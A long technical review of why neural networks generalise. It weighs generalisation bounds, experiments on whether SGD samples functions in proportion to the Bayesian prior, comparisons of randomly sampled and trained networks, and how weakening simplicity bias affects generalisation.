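Most bounds on the test error of neural networks are calculated from the trained weights. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested many of these bounds and found that small changes in training can alter their values drastically while the test error hardly changes. For example, they calculated the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output, for a 50-layer ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST. With SGD, the path norm started near 10^5 and fell as the training set grew. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and did not steadily rise or fall. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 10^5.

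A standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights was more stable, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10. The bound based on P(S) ranked the three datasets correctly, followed the slopes of their learning curves and rose smoothly with label corruption. Part of this comparison is one-sided, because P(S) is calculated without the trained network and so changes in training cannot affect it. Zhang and Louis count this as both a strength and a limitation. The limitation is that a fixed Gaussian process cannot capture feature learning, which can strongly affect learning curves on some data.

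Bounds on weights tend to be looser partly because they treat networks that compute the same function as different. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that the divergence between two distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions over weights that produce them. For example, reordering the 1,024 units of a hidden layer doesn't change the function, and there are 1,024! possible orderings. A weight distribution concentrated around one of them adds ln(1,024!), or about 6,078, to the divergence, which is more than four times ln(1/P(S)) in the MNIST example.

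Compression bounds avoid estimating P(S) altogether. They rest on an older result: if a function h fits all m training examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

Here P(h) is the prior probability of that single function. If a compression scheme chosen in advance can store the trained network in L bits, one can set P(h) = 2^(−L), so ln(1/P(h)) = L ln 2. The bound then applies to the compressed network, regardless of how it was trained.

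For two classes, this bound is better than guessing only if the compressed network takes up fewer bits than there are training examples. Matching the MNIST bound of 13.4% would require compressing a network to about 257 bytes while it still made no training errors. P(S) is much larger than the probability of any one such network because it adds up the probabilities of all the functions that fit the training data.

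Compression scales better because it needs no kernel matrix. In 2018 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used it to obtain non-trivial bounds for compressed networks trained on ImageNet, though Valle-Pérez and Louis describe these bounds as very loose. Later versions obtain tighter bounds by pruning the network, storing its weights at low precision or confining training to a small subspace of the weights. Lotfi and colleagues note that these steps make the network generalise worse, whereas adding weights usually improves generalisation but loosens the bound. Zhang and Louis likewise argue that the tightest compression bounds do not explain generalisation.

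A model with a billion weights, stored at four bits each, would need more than four billion independent examples for the simple two-class bound to fall below 50%. Language models train on more tokens than that, but neighbouring tokens are not independent, so one can't count each token as an example. The Gaussian process estimate of P(S) cannot replace compression at this scale, because it becomes impractical beyond about 100,000 examples.

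## Does gradient training pick functions in proportion to the prior?

To find out whether training picks functions as the posterior would, one has to compare how often training ends at a given function with how often random weights that fit the training set express it.

### A first test on seven-bit functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues made this comparison in 2018 with their seven-bit network. They chose a target function with a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 84, trained the network on 118 of its 128 rows, and recorded the labels it gave to the other ten. Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task, so they used two variants. One, adversarial SGD, keeps a running score of the errors on each example and puts the worst examples into the next batch more often. The other was Adam, which worked only with a squared-error loss. They estimated the posterior using the Gaussian process and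 expectation propagation.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, when the Gaussian process used a standard deviation parameter of 10 for weights and thresholds. The match was much worse with a parameter of 1. As with the error bounds, some of this sensitivity may come from the smooth step that the calculation puts between output and label. But the close match is weaker evidence because it depends on a parameter the researcher can choose.

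Some of the agreement also came from averaging each function's probability over many training sets. Both methods give zero probability to any function that doesn't fit the training set. A function that differs from the target in one row fits only the training sets that leave out that row, which is 10 in 128. A function that differs in two rows fits about 1 in 181, and one that differs in three fits about 1 in 2,800. Each extra wrong row therefore cuts both averages by a factor of at least 12, so even two very different learners would show some correlation. Valle Pérez and colleagues called the results promising and said the question needed much more work.

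### One hundred test images

The main test is *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard and colleagues mostly kept the training set fixed, which avoided this problem. They identified each function by its labels on a small test set, usually of 100 images. That leaves 2^100, or about 10^30, functions that fit the training data.

To estimate how often training finds each one, they drew fresh starting weights, trained until the first pass through the data with perfect training accuracy, and recorded the test labels. They repeated this between ten thousand and a million times for most systems and counted. The posterior took one of two routes, depending on the training objective:

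- For squared error, with labels coded as −1 and 1, the Gaussian process has an exact posterior. They sampled outputs for the test images from it, took the signs, and counted functions as before.
- For cross-entropy, the more usual objective in classification, there is no exact formula. They estimated P(f) and P(S) by expectation propagation and divided one by the other.

| Data | Two classes | Training and test examples | Network |
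|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even and odd digits | 10,000 and 100 | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two groups of clothing | 10,000 and 100 | The same, and several convolutional networks |
| IMDb film reviews | Positive and negative | 45,000 and 50 | LSTM |
| Ionosphere measurements | Two classes, from 34 features | 301 and 50 | Fully connected, three hidden layers of 256 units |

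The clearest result comes from MNIST with plain SGD and squared error, using a million training runs and a million posterior samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under each method. Each one's probability typically differed between the methods by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function that fits the training data is 10^-30. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples.

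The other systems also showed a correlation, both with SGD and with four variants that adapt the step size (Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop). For a convolutional network with max pooling on Fashion-MNIST, both methods produced one and the same function more than 99% of the time.

### How strong is this evidence?

The agreement on 913 functions is closer to a few separate successes than to 913. Mingard and colleagues found that the chance of misclassifying an image varies by many orders of magnitude between images, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. Multiplying the chances for the individual images therefore predicts a function's probability. Ten hard images give 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of right and wrong answers, so two methods that agree on ten error rates will agree on about a thousand functions.

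A comparison with the neural tangent kernel suggests that SGD and the posterior agree more than they would if they were just two competent classifiers that found the same images hard. The kernel describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps in an infinitely wide network. Its average test error was 1.69%, between the posterior's 1.61% and SGD's 1.88%. Yet the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs, although its sample was ten times as large. So similar accuracy does not guarantee similar functions, and SGD's functions were closer to the posterior's than to the kernel's. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the infinitely small steps explain the difference, but they had not confirmed this.

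The Bayesian probabilities are also approximate. Expectation propagation seemed to overestimate probabilities in 2018, but the later study concluded that it underestimates them, especially for complex targets. To correct for this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied its estimates by a constant that made them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. The overall level of agreement in the LSTM plot therefore comes from the correction, and only the relative probabilities count as evidence. With squared error, which needs no correction, the LSTM probabilities from the two methods were of the same order. But the functions found by both methods covered just 77% of the training runs and 54% of the posterior samples, partly because there were only 2,200 runs.

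Mingard and colleagues also tested the seven-bit network without either approximation. They drew its weights ten billion times, kept the draws that fit 32 rows of a target function, and compared how often each resulting function appeared with how often SGD found it. For all seven targets, the two frequencies were correlated and similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did. This would be the most convincing result in the study if the targets had not been limited to functions that random networks often compute.

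None of these comparisons covers rare functions. A million runs cannot measure a probability much below one in a million, and the plots compare only functions that appeared at least ten times. For functions with many test errors, Mingard and colleagues could calculate only the posterior probability, which fell roughly exponentially with the number of errors. They "can only conjecture" that SGD follows the same decline.

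### Where training departs from the posterior

The posterior depends on the architecture and the data, so it is the same whichever optimiser one uses. The test error is not. These are the averages for the fully connected network on MNIST with cross-entropy:

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
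| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |

Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order because they are tiny next to the 50% error of guessing. They still matter when choosing an optimiser, since the worst setting makes 2.6 times as many errors as the best. The details are also hard to predict. With squared error, the trend reversed and larger batches gave lower test error. Training for 64 more epochs (passes through the data) after first fitting the training data perfectly reduced the scatter around the Bayesian prediction and lowered Adam's error to about 1.7%.

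Gradient training and posterior sampling agreed less when the data did not favour a small set of functions. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, only about 40% of Adagrad runs ended at a function that posterior sampling also found. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. Some mismatch is inevitable when the runs spread over many rare functions. But the average test error was 13.4% for SGD and 5.8% for the posterior, so SGD regularly ended at functions that are very unlikely under the posterior. The close agreement on clean MNIST may therefore be typical only of problems where a few functions dominate.

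Training can also add its own preference for simplicity. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied a discrete network in which the smallest weights that compute a given function correspond to the shortest OR of ANDs for that function. The prior already favours functions with short expressions, and weight decay strengthens that bias by penalising functions that need longer ones.

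### Why would training follow the prior at all?

In a linear model, gradient descent can sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, both weights start from a standard normal distribution, and the only training example is x = (1, 0) with target 1. Gradient descent moves w1 to 1 and leaves w2 unchanged because x2 is zero. After training, w1 is 1 and w2 still has a standard normal distribution, which is the Bayesian posterior. The same holds for linear regression in general.

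For real networks the argument is less rigorous. Mingard and colleagues compare the volume of weights that express a function with its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, we would expect the basins to differ in the same direction. This reasoning holds only if the differences in volume outweigh everything else that affects training, and that limitation is consistent with the poor match on randomised labels.

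Skalse, who also co-wrote this study, concludes more broadly that neural networks are roughly Bayesian. On this view, training amounts to updating the random network's prior on the data, and this prior explains most of the trained network's generalisation. The view also predicts that networks will fail on functions with a small volume, such as copying the input. A fully connected network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones. The last bit of an odd number is always 1, so always outputting 1 for that bit fits the training data as well as copying it does.

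Critics accept that random sampling is a good first approximation to gradient training, but dispute how much the remaining differences matter. Other experiments and theory point to biases in SGD itself. Even if the two methods differ little in average accuracy, they could differ greatly in which rare functions they can reach. The MNIST results cannot settle this because they don't cover rare functions.

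A separate line of theory treats SGD as a random walk. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise, samples from the posterior if it runs long enough. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would do the same if the noise in its gradients were the same everywhere and in every direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a stable distribution around an optimum, and that this distribution approximates the posterior for suitable settings. Neither result covers Mingard and colleagues' main runs, which stopped at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, long before SGD would reach equilibrium.

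Scherlis and Belrose give a simple case where gradient training does not sample from the posterior. Suppose the loss is ½hθ² in each direction, where h is the curvature, and the weights start from a standard normal distribution. After time t, gradient descent with very small steps has shrunk the variance to e^(−2ht). At t = 1 this is 0.14 for h = 1 and 2 × 10^-9 for h = 10, while the posterior variance, 1/(1 + h), is 0.5 and 0.09. Training therefore concentrates the weights in steep directions far more than the posterior does. Scherlis and Belrose regard the strict claim that training samples from the posterior as "likely false" for real networks. But this mismatch need not affect which function training finds if all the weights in the region give the same labels.

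### Volume and density

Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a weaker claim. Take two regions of weight space, A and B, that both fit the training data. Let V be the probability that the initial weights fall in a region, and D the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability density there. Then

ln [P(A)/P(B)] = ln [V(A)/V(B)] + ln [D(A)/D(B)]

where P is the probability that training ends in the region. Under the strict claim the last term is zero. Under the weaker one it only has to be smaller than the volume term.

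They tested part of this with their method for estimating the volume around a trained network. They trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10, and then a "poisoned" version with an extra term in the objective that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. Both fit the training data, but the poisoned network generalised worse and had a smaller estimated volume, with or without the correction for curvature. Its volume was larger than the normal network's for much of training and fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on ordinary validation images and on the separate set diverged strongly.

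This supports the idea that networks that generalise badly occupy less volume. It doesn't show that volume is why ordinary training avoids them, because the experiment measured V and not D. Measuring D would require knowing how many starting points lead to each kind of network, which Scherlis and Belrose suggest as future work. They also say it is unclear how accurate their volume estimates are.

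### Does training forget where it started?

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how the scale of the starting weights affects test accuracy after training. They trained ResNets on CIFAR10 from 25 initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten random seeds for each. They defined initialisation memory as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across the scales.

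A nine-layer ResNet trained using SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 had a gap of 26.5 percentage points, although training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs hardly changed the gap. At the same learning rate, the gap was 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon, another adaptive method. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images reduced the gap to 0.0 and reached the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

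A model with two weights shows how such a memory can persist. If the output is a·b·x, gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and b² by equal amounts, so a² − b² keeps its initial value forever. Weight decay shrinks this difference exponentially, and finite steps disturb it slowly. Das and colleagues use this to explain why the number of epochs is a poor measure of forgetting. With η for the learning rate at each step, b for the batch size and λ for the strength of weight decay, they propose three clocks, each summed over all steps:

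- for plain SGD, η²/b
- for weight decay, λη
- for adaptive methods, η

SGD at a low learning rate reaches only about 0.0007 on its clock after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, so the extra training made no difference. At a higher learning rate, the gap was still 17.4 points when weight decay brought the clock to 0.94, but it fell below one point at 4.7. The clocks come from simplified models, and the experiments cover only ResNets on CIFAR10.

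Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the prior at initialisation. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because training can remove the effect of the initial scale and still pick functions in proportion to the prior. These ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer and so cancels the scale of the weights before it. Changing the initial scale should therefore leave the prior over functions almost unchanged, and sampling from the posterior would give almost no gap. The 26.5-point gap is better evidence that SGD at a low learning rate departs from the posterior than that it preserves the prior. One likely cause is that a step of a given size changes the direction of large weight vectors less than that of small ones.

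A trained network may also retain traces of its particular initial weights, which averaging over seeds hides. Li and colleagues detected faint traces of this kind by matching trained language models to their own initial weights. But such traces reveal little about the prior's influence. Guess-and-check sampling keeps the initial draw as the final network and samples exactly from the posterior. Langevin dynamics, run for long enough, retains no trace of its starting point and samples from the same posterior. To measure the prior's influence, one has to change the probabilities of the functions themselves and see whether the trained networks change with them.

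## Do random networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

If generalisation comes mostly from the prior, networks that fit the training set without gradient descent should have nearly the same test accuracy as trained ones. Guess-and-check sampling tests this by redrawing random weights until a network fits the training set. The method needs no infinite-width theory or numerical approximation, so researchers can compare its networks directly with trained networks of the same design.

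Guess-and-check experiments have used at most a few dozen training examples because fitting more can take too many random draws. Under a uniform prior over labellings, fitting 16 examples from two classes takes about 65,000 draws on average, fitting 32 takes 4.3 billion, and fitting 30 examples from ten classes takes 10^30. A biased prior can need fewer draws, but one that favours putting nearly everything in one class can need even more when the training set is balanced.

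### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared guess-and-check with SGD on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using a version with over 10,000 weights. For guess-and-check, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept the networks that fit the training set, which was 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. These random networks had test accuracy comparable to that of SGD-trained networks and much higher than that of linear models, even though a network of this size can fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

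To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weight settings that fit the training set, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose quote them as describing "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". Volume here means total probability under the distribution from which the weights are drawn. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the individual regions of good solutions therefore need not be large if there are many of them. The hypothesis could be true even if a single bad region were bigger than any good one.

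The agreement with SGD depended on which networks the researchers compared. In a ReLU network that fits the data, making the weights larger lowers the cross-entropy loss without changing any predicted label. For example, scaling up the weights until the correct label leads by 10 instead of 1 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled every layer to a standard size before calculating the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss, and compared random and trained networks within each bin. Networks with a lower normalised loss did better on test images, even though all of them fit the training set. The researchers acknowledge in their slides that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guess-and-check networks have a high loss.

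The comparison is evidence that random and trained networks generalise about equally well at the same normalised loss. It doesn't show that a typical random network matches a typical trained one, because SGD may be biased towards low losses that random draws rarely reach.

Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets with other gradient-free methods, such as Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's. They acknowledge that this is not direct evidence for the volume hypothesis. A search that improves a network step by step does not sample the fitting networks in proportion to their volume.

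### A better start for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 make a network's outputs very large. Once such a network fits the training set, its loss is close to zero, its gradients are tiny and SGD nearly stops, leaving some training images very close to the decision boundary. Guess-and-check avoids this problem because the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect the labels the network predicts.

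Peleg and Hein used SGD and guess-and-check to produce 2,000 LeNets each, all of which fit the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3% while guess-and-check stayed about the same, so the guess-and-check networks made more than four times as many errors. Peleg and Hein did not use weight decay, altered copies of the images or learning-rate schedules, so none of these can explain SGD's higher accuracy.

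They also used networks found by guess-and-check as starting points for SGD. These networks already labelled every training image correctly, but further training almost always improved their test accuracy. The final networks were no better or worse than those trained from ordinary random weights. Much of SGD's advantage here therefore seems to come after the network has fit the data, as training moves the decision boundary away from the training images.

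This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for very small training sets. The networks that SGD finds exist in the same weight space, but random sampling seldom finds them. Even so, 83% accuracy is far above the 50% that a uniform prior would give, so the prior accounts for much of what a network can learn from 16 images.

### Width and depth

Wider networks often generalise better, which is part of the puzzle of why networks with too many weights generalise at all. Peleg and Hein tested whether this comes from the prior by varying the width of a small ResNet, a fully connected network and LeNet. For each training set size, up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10, they collected 100 networks that fit the data, and repeated this with four different training sets.

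SGD improved with width, but guess-and-check and the probability that a random network fits the training set barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect from the Gaussian process limit, since a wide network's prior converges as the width grows. In these experiments, the benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess-and-check also improves with width, but they compared networks within the same bin of normalised loss. Peleg and Hein argue that this normalisation, which rescales the weights, doesn't make losses comparable across widths. They instead divided the network's output by its steepest measured slope, which gives a rough estimate of an image's distance from the decision boundary. Within bins of the loss computed this way, guess-and-check got worse with width.

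Depth had a different effect. As Peleg and Hein added layers, guess-and-check became less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training set at all. Because accuracy mostly changed in similar ways for both methods, Peleg and Hein attribute the decline to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and deep networks are known to do well with enough data.

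Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that in a simplified model, guess-and-check generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The task is to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. In the simplest case, rank one, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The model's guess is a product of d weight matrices, where d is the depth, with an optional activation function between them. The width k is the inner dimension of the product.

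A 2 × 2 matrix with two linear layers shows why width matters. If k = 1, each entry is a_i·b_j, so three entries determine the fourth:

w22 = w12·w21 / w11

With larger k, each entry is a sum of k such products. As k grows, the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables, and knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues proved the general version for activation functions with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as linear and tanh. For a fixed threshold of training error,

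P(good on unmeasured part | fits measurements) − P(good on unmeasured part) → 0 as k → ∞

and with Gaussian weights the difference is at most of order 1/√k. A very wide random network that fits the measurements is thus no better than one drawn without looking at them. Gradient descent from small starting weights, by contrast, provably recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case if the measurements are suitable. This is a proven case in which good generalisation requires gradient descent or something else that favours low rank.

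The theorem depends on its inputs being at right angles to one another, which images are not. Each column of the matrix is the network's output for an input with a single 1 in it. With the activation functions in the theorem, a wide random network's outputs for such inputs are uncorrelated, so the label of one input carries no information about the label of another. Two pictures of the same digit are usually correlated to begin with, which may be why Peleg and Hein saw no collapse when they widened their networks.

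Greater depth, by contrast, can help random networks that fit the data generalise. A random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and in a long product of random matrices these differences compound until one direction dominates and the product is nearly rank one. If the target matrix also has rank one, the layers are linear and each draw is rescaled so that the product has size one, a random network that fits suitable measurements of the target recovers it except with a probability of order 1/d. The theorem relies on the target having rank one, because the deep prior favours rank one whatever the target is.

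In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess-and-check again got worse with width and better with depth up to ten layers. This held even with leaky ReLU units, which the theorems don't cover. Alexander and colleagues could not test ordinary ReLU units, because these set so many entries to zero that finding a fit took too many draws.

Width does less damage when there is enough data. Madhow and Wang extended the narrow-teacher theorem to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights, drawn uniformly from those that fit. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data closely enough, the error of a random network of width W and depth D trained on n examples is at most of order

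w·d·W·D / n

apart from logarithmic factors and the number of inputs and outputs. A continuous draw never matches a given weight exactly, so their proof counts all the weight settings close enough to the small network's to give nearly the same outputs. The larger network has about W²D weights, so the bound is much better than a count of weights when w·d is far below W. It still grows with W, and for a fixed number of examples it eventually guarantees nothing, so it does not conflict with the result on wide matrix factorisation.

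Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order W·ε for large enough training sets. For a network of width W = 1,000, the bound is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Larger training sets

Results from physics-based methods on larger training sets seemed to support the volume hypothesis much more strongly. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) measured the entropy of a small fully connected network whose task was to separate points on spirals. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weights that give a particular training and test performance. Among networks with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

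In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this to four tasks and larger networks. They used molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms, but treated the weights as atomic positions and the loss as energy. At low training loss, the largest volume of weight space generally had test performance as good as SGD's or better, which they call the high-entropy advantage. In the journal version (2026), they add that the advantage is stronger in narrower networks and that it had disappeared in one task at a width of 1,000. That exception fits Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD gains more from width than random sampling does.

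A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), used arithmetic with remainders to compare networks sampled in this way with networks trained by AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After both had memorised some new, noisy examples, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko proposed that training set size explains the conflict. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, and Yang and colleagues far more. To study sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues applied the Wang-Landau random walk described earlier to their binary-weight networks, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes.

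To save time, they tracked only networks with at most five training errors and a limited range of test accuracies. They split this range into overlapping parts, each with its own random walk, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. The longest run still took 645 hours.

The result for random sampling is the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors. For comparison, the researchers trained the same architectures by gradient descent, using a method designed for binary weights. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy for random sampling, then for gradient descent on the full training set. The deeper network has an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one has 128 hidden units instead of 64.

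| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5%, 58.7% | 66.6%, 83.2% | 75.0%, 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5%, 55.2% | 70.5%, 78.8% | 72.9%, 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9%, 59.5% | 68.7%, 84.1% | 77.1%, 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7%, 58.8% | 62.1%, 76.5% | 67.3%, 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4%, 53.6% | 61.5%, 72.8% | 65.6%, 71.0% |
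| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4%, 61.2% | 62.0%, 77.5% | 68.1%, 79.6% |

Trained networks generalised better in every case, but their lead generally shrank as the training set grew. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points with 30 training images to 16.6 and then to 13.5 with 600. Random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over the 10% accuracy expected from guessing when there were 30 images, and 83% when there were 600. Accuracy also varied less among the random networks that fit the data as the training set grew.

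The MNIST results don't clearly show random sampling catching up with gradient descent as the number of images grows. For the deeper network, gradient descent's lead grew again from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. A gap measured in points also tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the ratio of their errors matters too. Between 30 and 600 images, this ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's fell for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST but rose for all three on MNIST. For the base network on MNIST, it rose from 1.7 to 2.2.

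Noise in the gradients does not explain the trained networks' lead. The researchers also trained with small batches, as SGD does, and full-batch gradient descent had higher average accuracy than small-batch training in 16 of the 18 cases. Width and depth had different effects than in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The wider network improved random sampling in five of six comparisons, but only by a point or two, and the deeper one helped in three and hurt in three.

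Training set size is a plausible reason for the conflicting results, but it may not be the only one. Guess-and-check accepts any network that gets every training label right, however narrowly, while Yang and colleagues looked at networks with a low training loss and limited the size of the weights. Such networks probably separate the classes by a wider margin, and Chiang and colleagues found that random networks with a lower normalised loss generalise better. Pakman and colleagues required only correct labels, and the gap between random and trained networks never closed in their experiments. A useful next experiment would vary the loss threshold and the size of the training set separately.

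The difference may shrink with much more data. On 10,000 MNIST images, the approximate posterior of Mingard and colleagues made slightly fewer errors than SGD. But that posterior came from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and nobody can run guess-and-check on a training set of that size.

### Does volume explain anything?

Even if good solutions fill most of the volume, one can still ask why. Pakman and colleagues argue that the volume hypothesis is either circular or poorly defined as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalises well depends on the test data as well as on the weights and the training set. With the same prior and training set, good solutions in the earlier perceptron example fill half of the volume that fits the data if the true rule is OR, and none of it if the rule is AND.

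Simplicity bias doesn't have this problem, because one can measure it before choosing a target. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, arising when the prior favours simple functions and the target is simple. The narrow-teacher theorem makes this precise for one kind of simplicity.

That criticism applies to the hypothesis as an explanation, but the hypothesis is still a falsifiable prediction about a particular architecture and data set. Even if a network's prior favours simple functions and the target is simple, the bias may be too weak for most networks that fit the data to generalise well. With 16 training images of two digits, the typical random network that fit them was wrong about one time in six, while the networks SGD found were wrong about one time in 27.

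## Does weakening the bias make trained networks generalise worse?

Changing the prior and retraining the network to see whether it generalises differently is a more direct test than comparing trained networks with random ones. In their 2025 study of the seven-bit system, Mingard and colleagues did this with tanh networks, whose simplicity bias weakens as larger weights push them into the chaotic regime. ReLU networks are unsuitable because their bias barely changes with the weight scale.

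### Turning the bias down

The network had ten layers, with 40 units in each hidden layer. The researchers drew each weight from a normal distribution with variance σ_w² divided by the layer width, and varied the weight scale σ_w from 1 to 8. At scale 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network and followed Zipf's law. At larger scales, the most frequent functions became rarer.

They then trained networks initialised at scales 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 rows, using adversarial SGD and cross-entropy loss, until the networks made no training errors. For each target function, they used 1,000 random initialisations and counted the errors on the other 64 rows. The scale-8 networks generalised much worse than the scale-1 networks on simple targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picks uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training rows did no better than chance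 on any target.

The two networks also made different kinds of errors. When training started from scale 1, the function it found most often was usually simpler than the target. When training started from scale 8, that function was usually more complex than the target, although a simpler function would have fitted the training rows equally well.

Mingard and colleagues built most of their targets by shuffling strings of 0s and 1s instead of sampling random networks, so that the targets would not share the networks' other biases. But most of the simple targets made this way contain few 0s or few 1s, so some further experiments used targets made by repeating a short random string.

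Every learner gets half of the unseen rows wrong on average over all 2^128 possible targets, so a network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. The shortfall on each complex target can be tiny because there are so many of them, but the trained networks could do visibly worse than guessing on parity.

### Why a huge preference can be too weak

Even at scale 8, the prior favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. To see why this isn't enough, suppose that there are about 2^K functions of complexity K and that each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The total probability of complexity level K is then

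P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and every complexity level is equally likely. If α is even slightly below 1, the number of functions grows faster with complexity than their probabilities fall, so complex functions dominate.

Zipf's law gives the same flat distribution. With 2^128 functions, it assigns 1/128 of the total probability to each doubling of the rank. If the ranking follows complexity, each extra bit of complexity doubles the rank, so each level of complexity gets the same share.

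The measured P(K) was nearly flat at scale 1 and rose steeply with complexity at scale 8. These measurements use every draw, including functions that appeared only once, so they avoid the main weakness of the earlier plots of individual probabilities and show how complex a typical random network's function is, which those plots could not.

The figure of 10^25 relies on extrapolation, because at scale 8 the simplest functions would have a probability of about 3 × 10^-14, far too low to appear in 10^8 draws. The researchers extended the measured P(K) along a straight line on a logarithmic plot, then divided it by an estimate of the number of functions at each level of complexity. They call this approximation crude. With five-bit inputs, where simple functions do appear at scale 8, P(K) also grew exponentially, which supports the extrapolation.

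In the idealised formula, a factor of 10^25 over 128 bits corresponds to α ≈ 0.65. With this α, a random network computes a function of complexity 64 or less about once in 5.5 million draws, compared with half of all draws when α = 1.

The same numbers give a rough idea of the effect of training data. A function unrelated to the target fits 64 training labels by chance with probability 2^(−64), so unrelated functions together keep about 2^(−64) of the prior, while the target keeps all of its own probability. The target outweighs all these functions combined if its complexity is below about 57 bits when the slope α is 1, or below about 26 bits when α is 0.65. This calculation ignores functions that differ from the target in only a few rows, but it shows how a modest change in the slope can make a network overfit instead of generalise.

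In practice, the bias cancels the growth in the number of functions less exactly than it does in the formula. Lempel-Ziv scores for these strings go up to 179, although no truth table needs much more than 128 bits, so the measure stretches the complex end of the scale. A nearly flat curve under one imperfect measure is too weak to support the abstract's claim that the bias "exactly counteracts" this growth.

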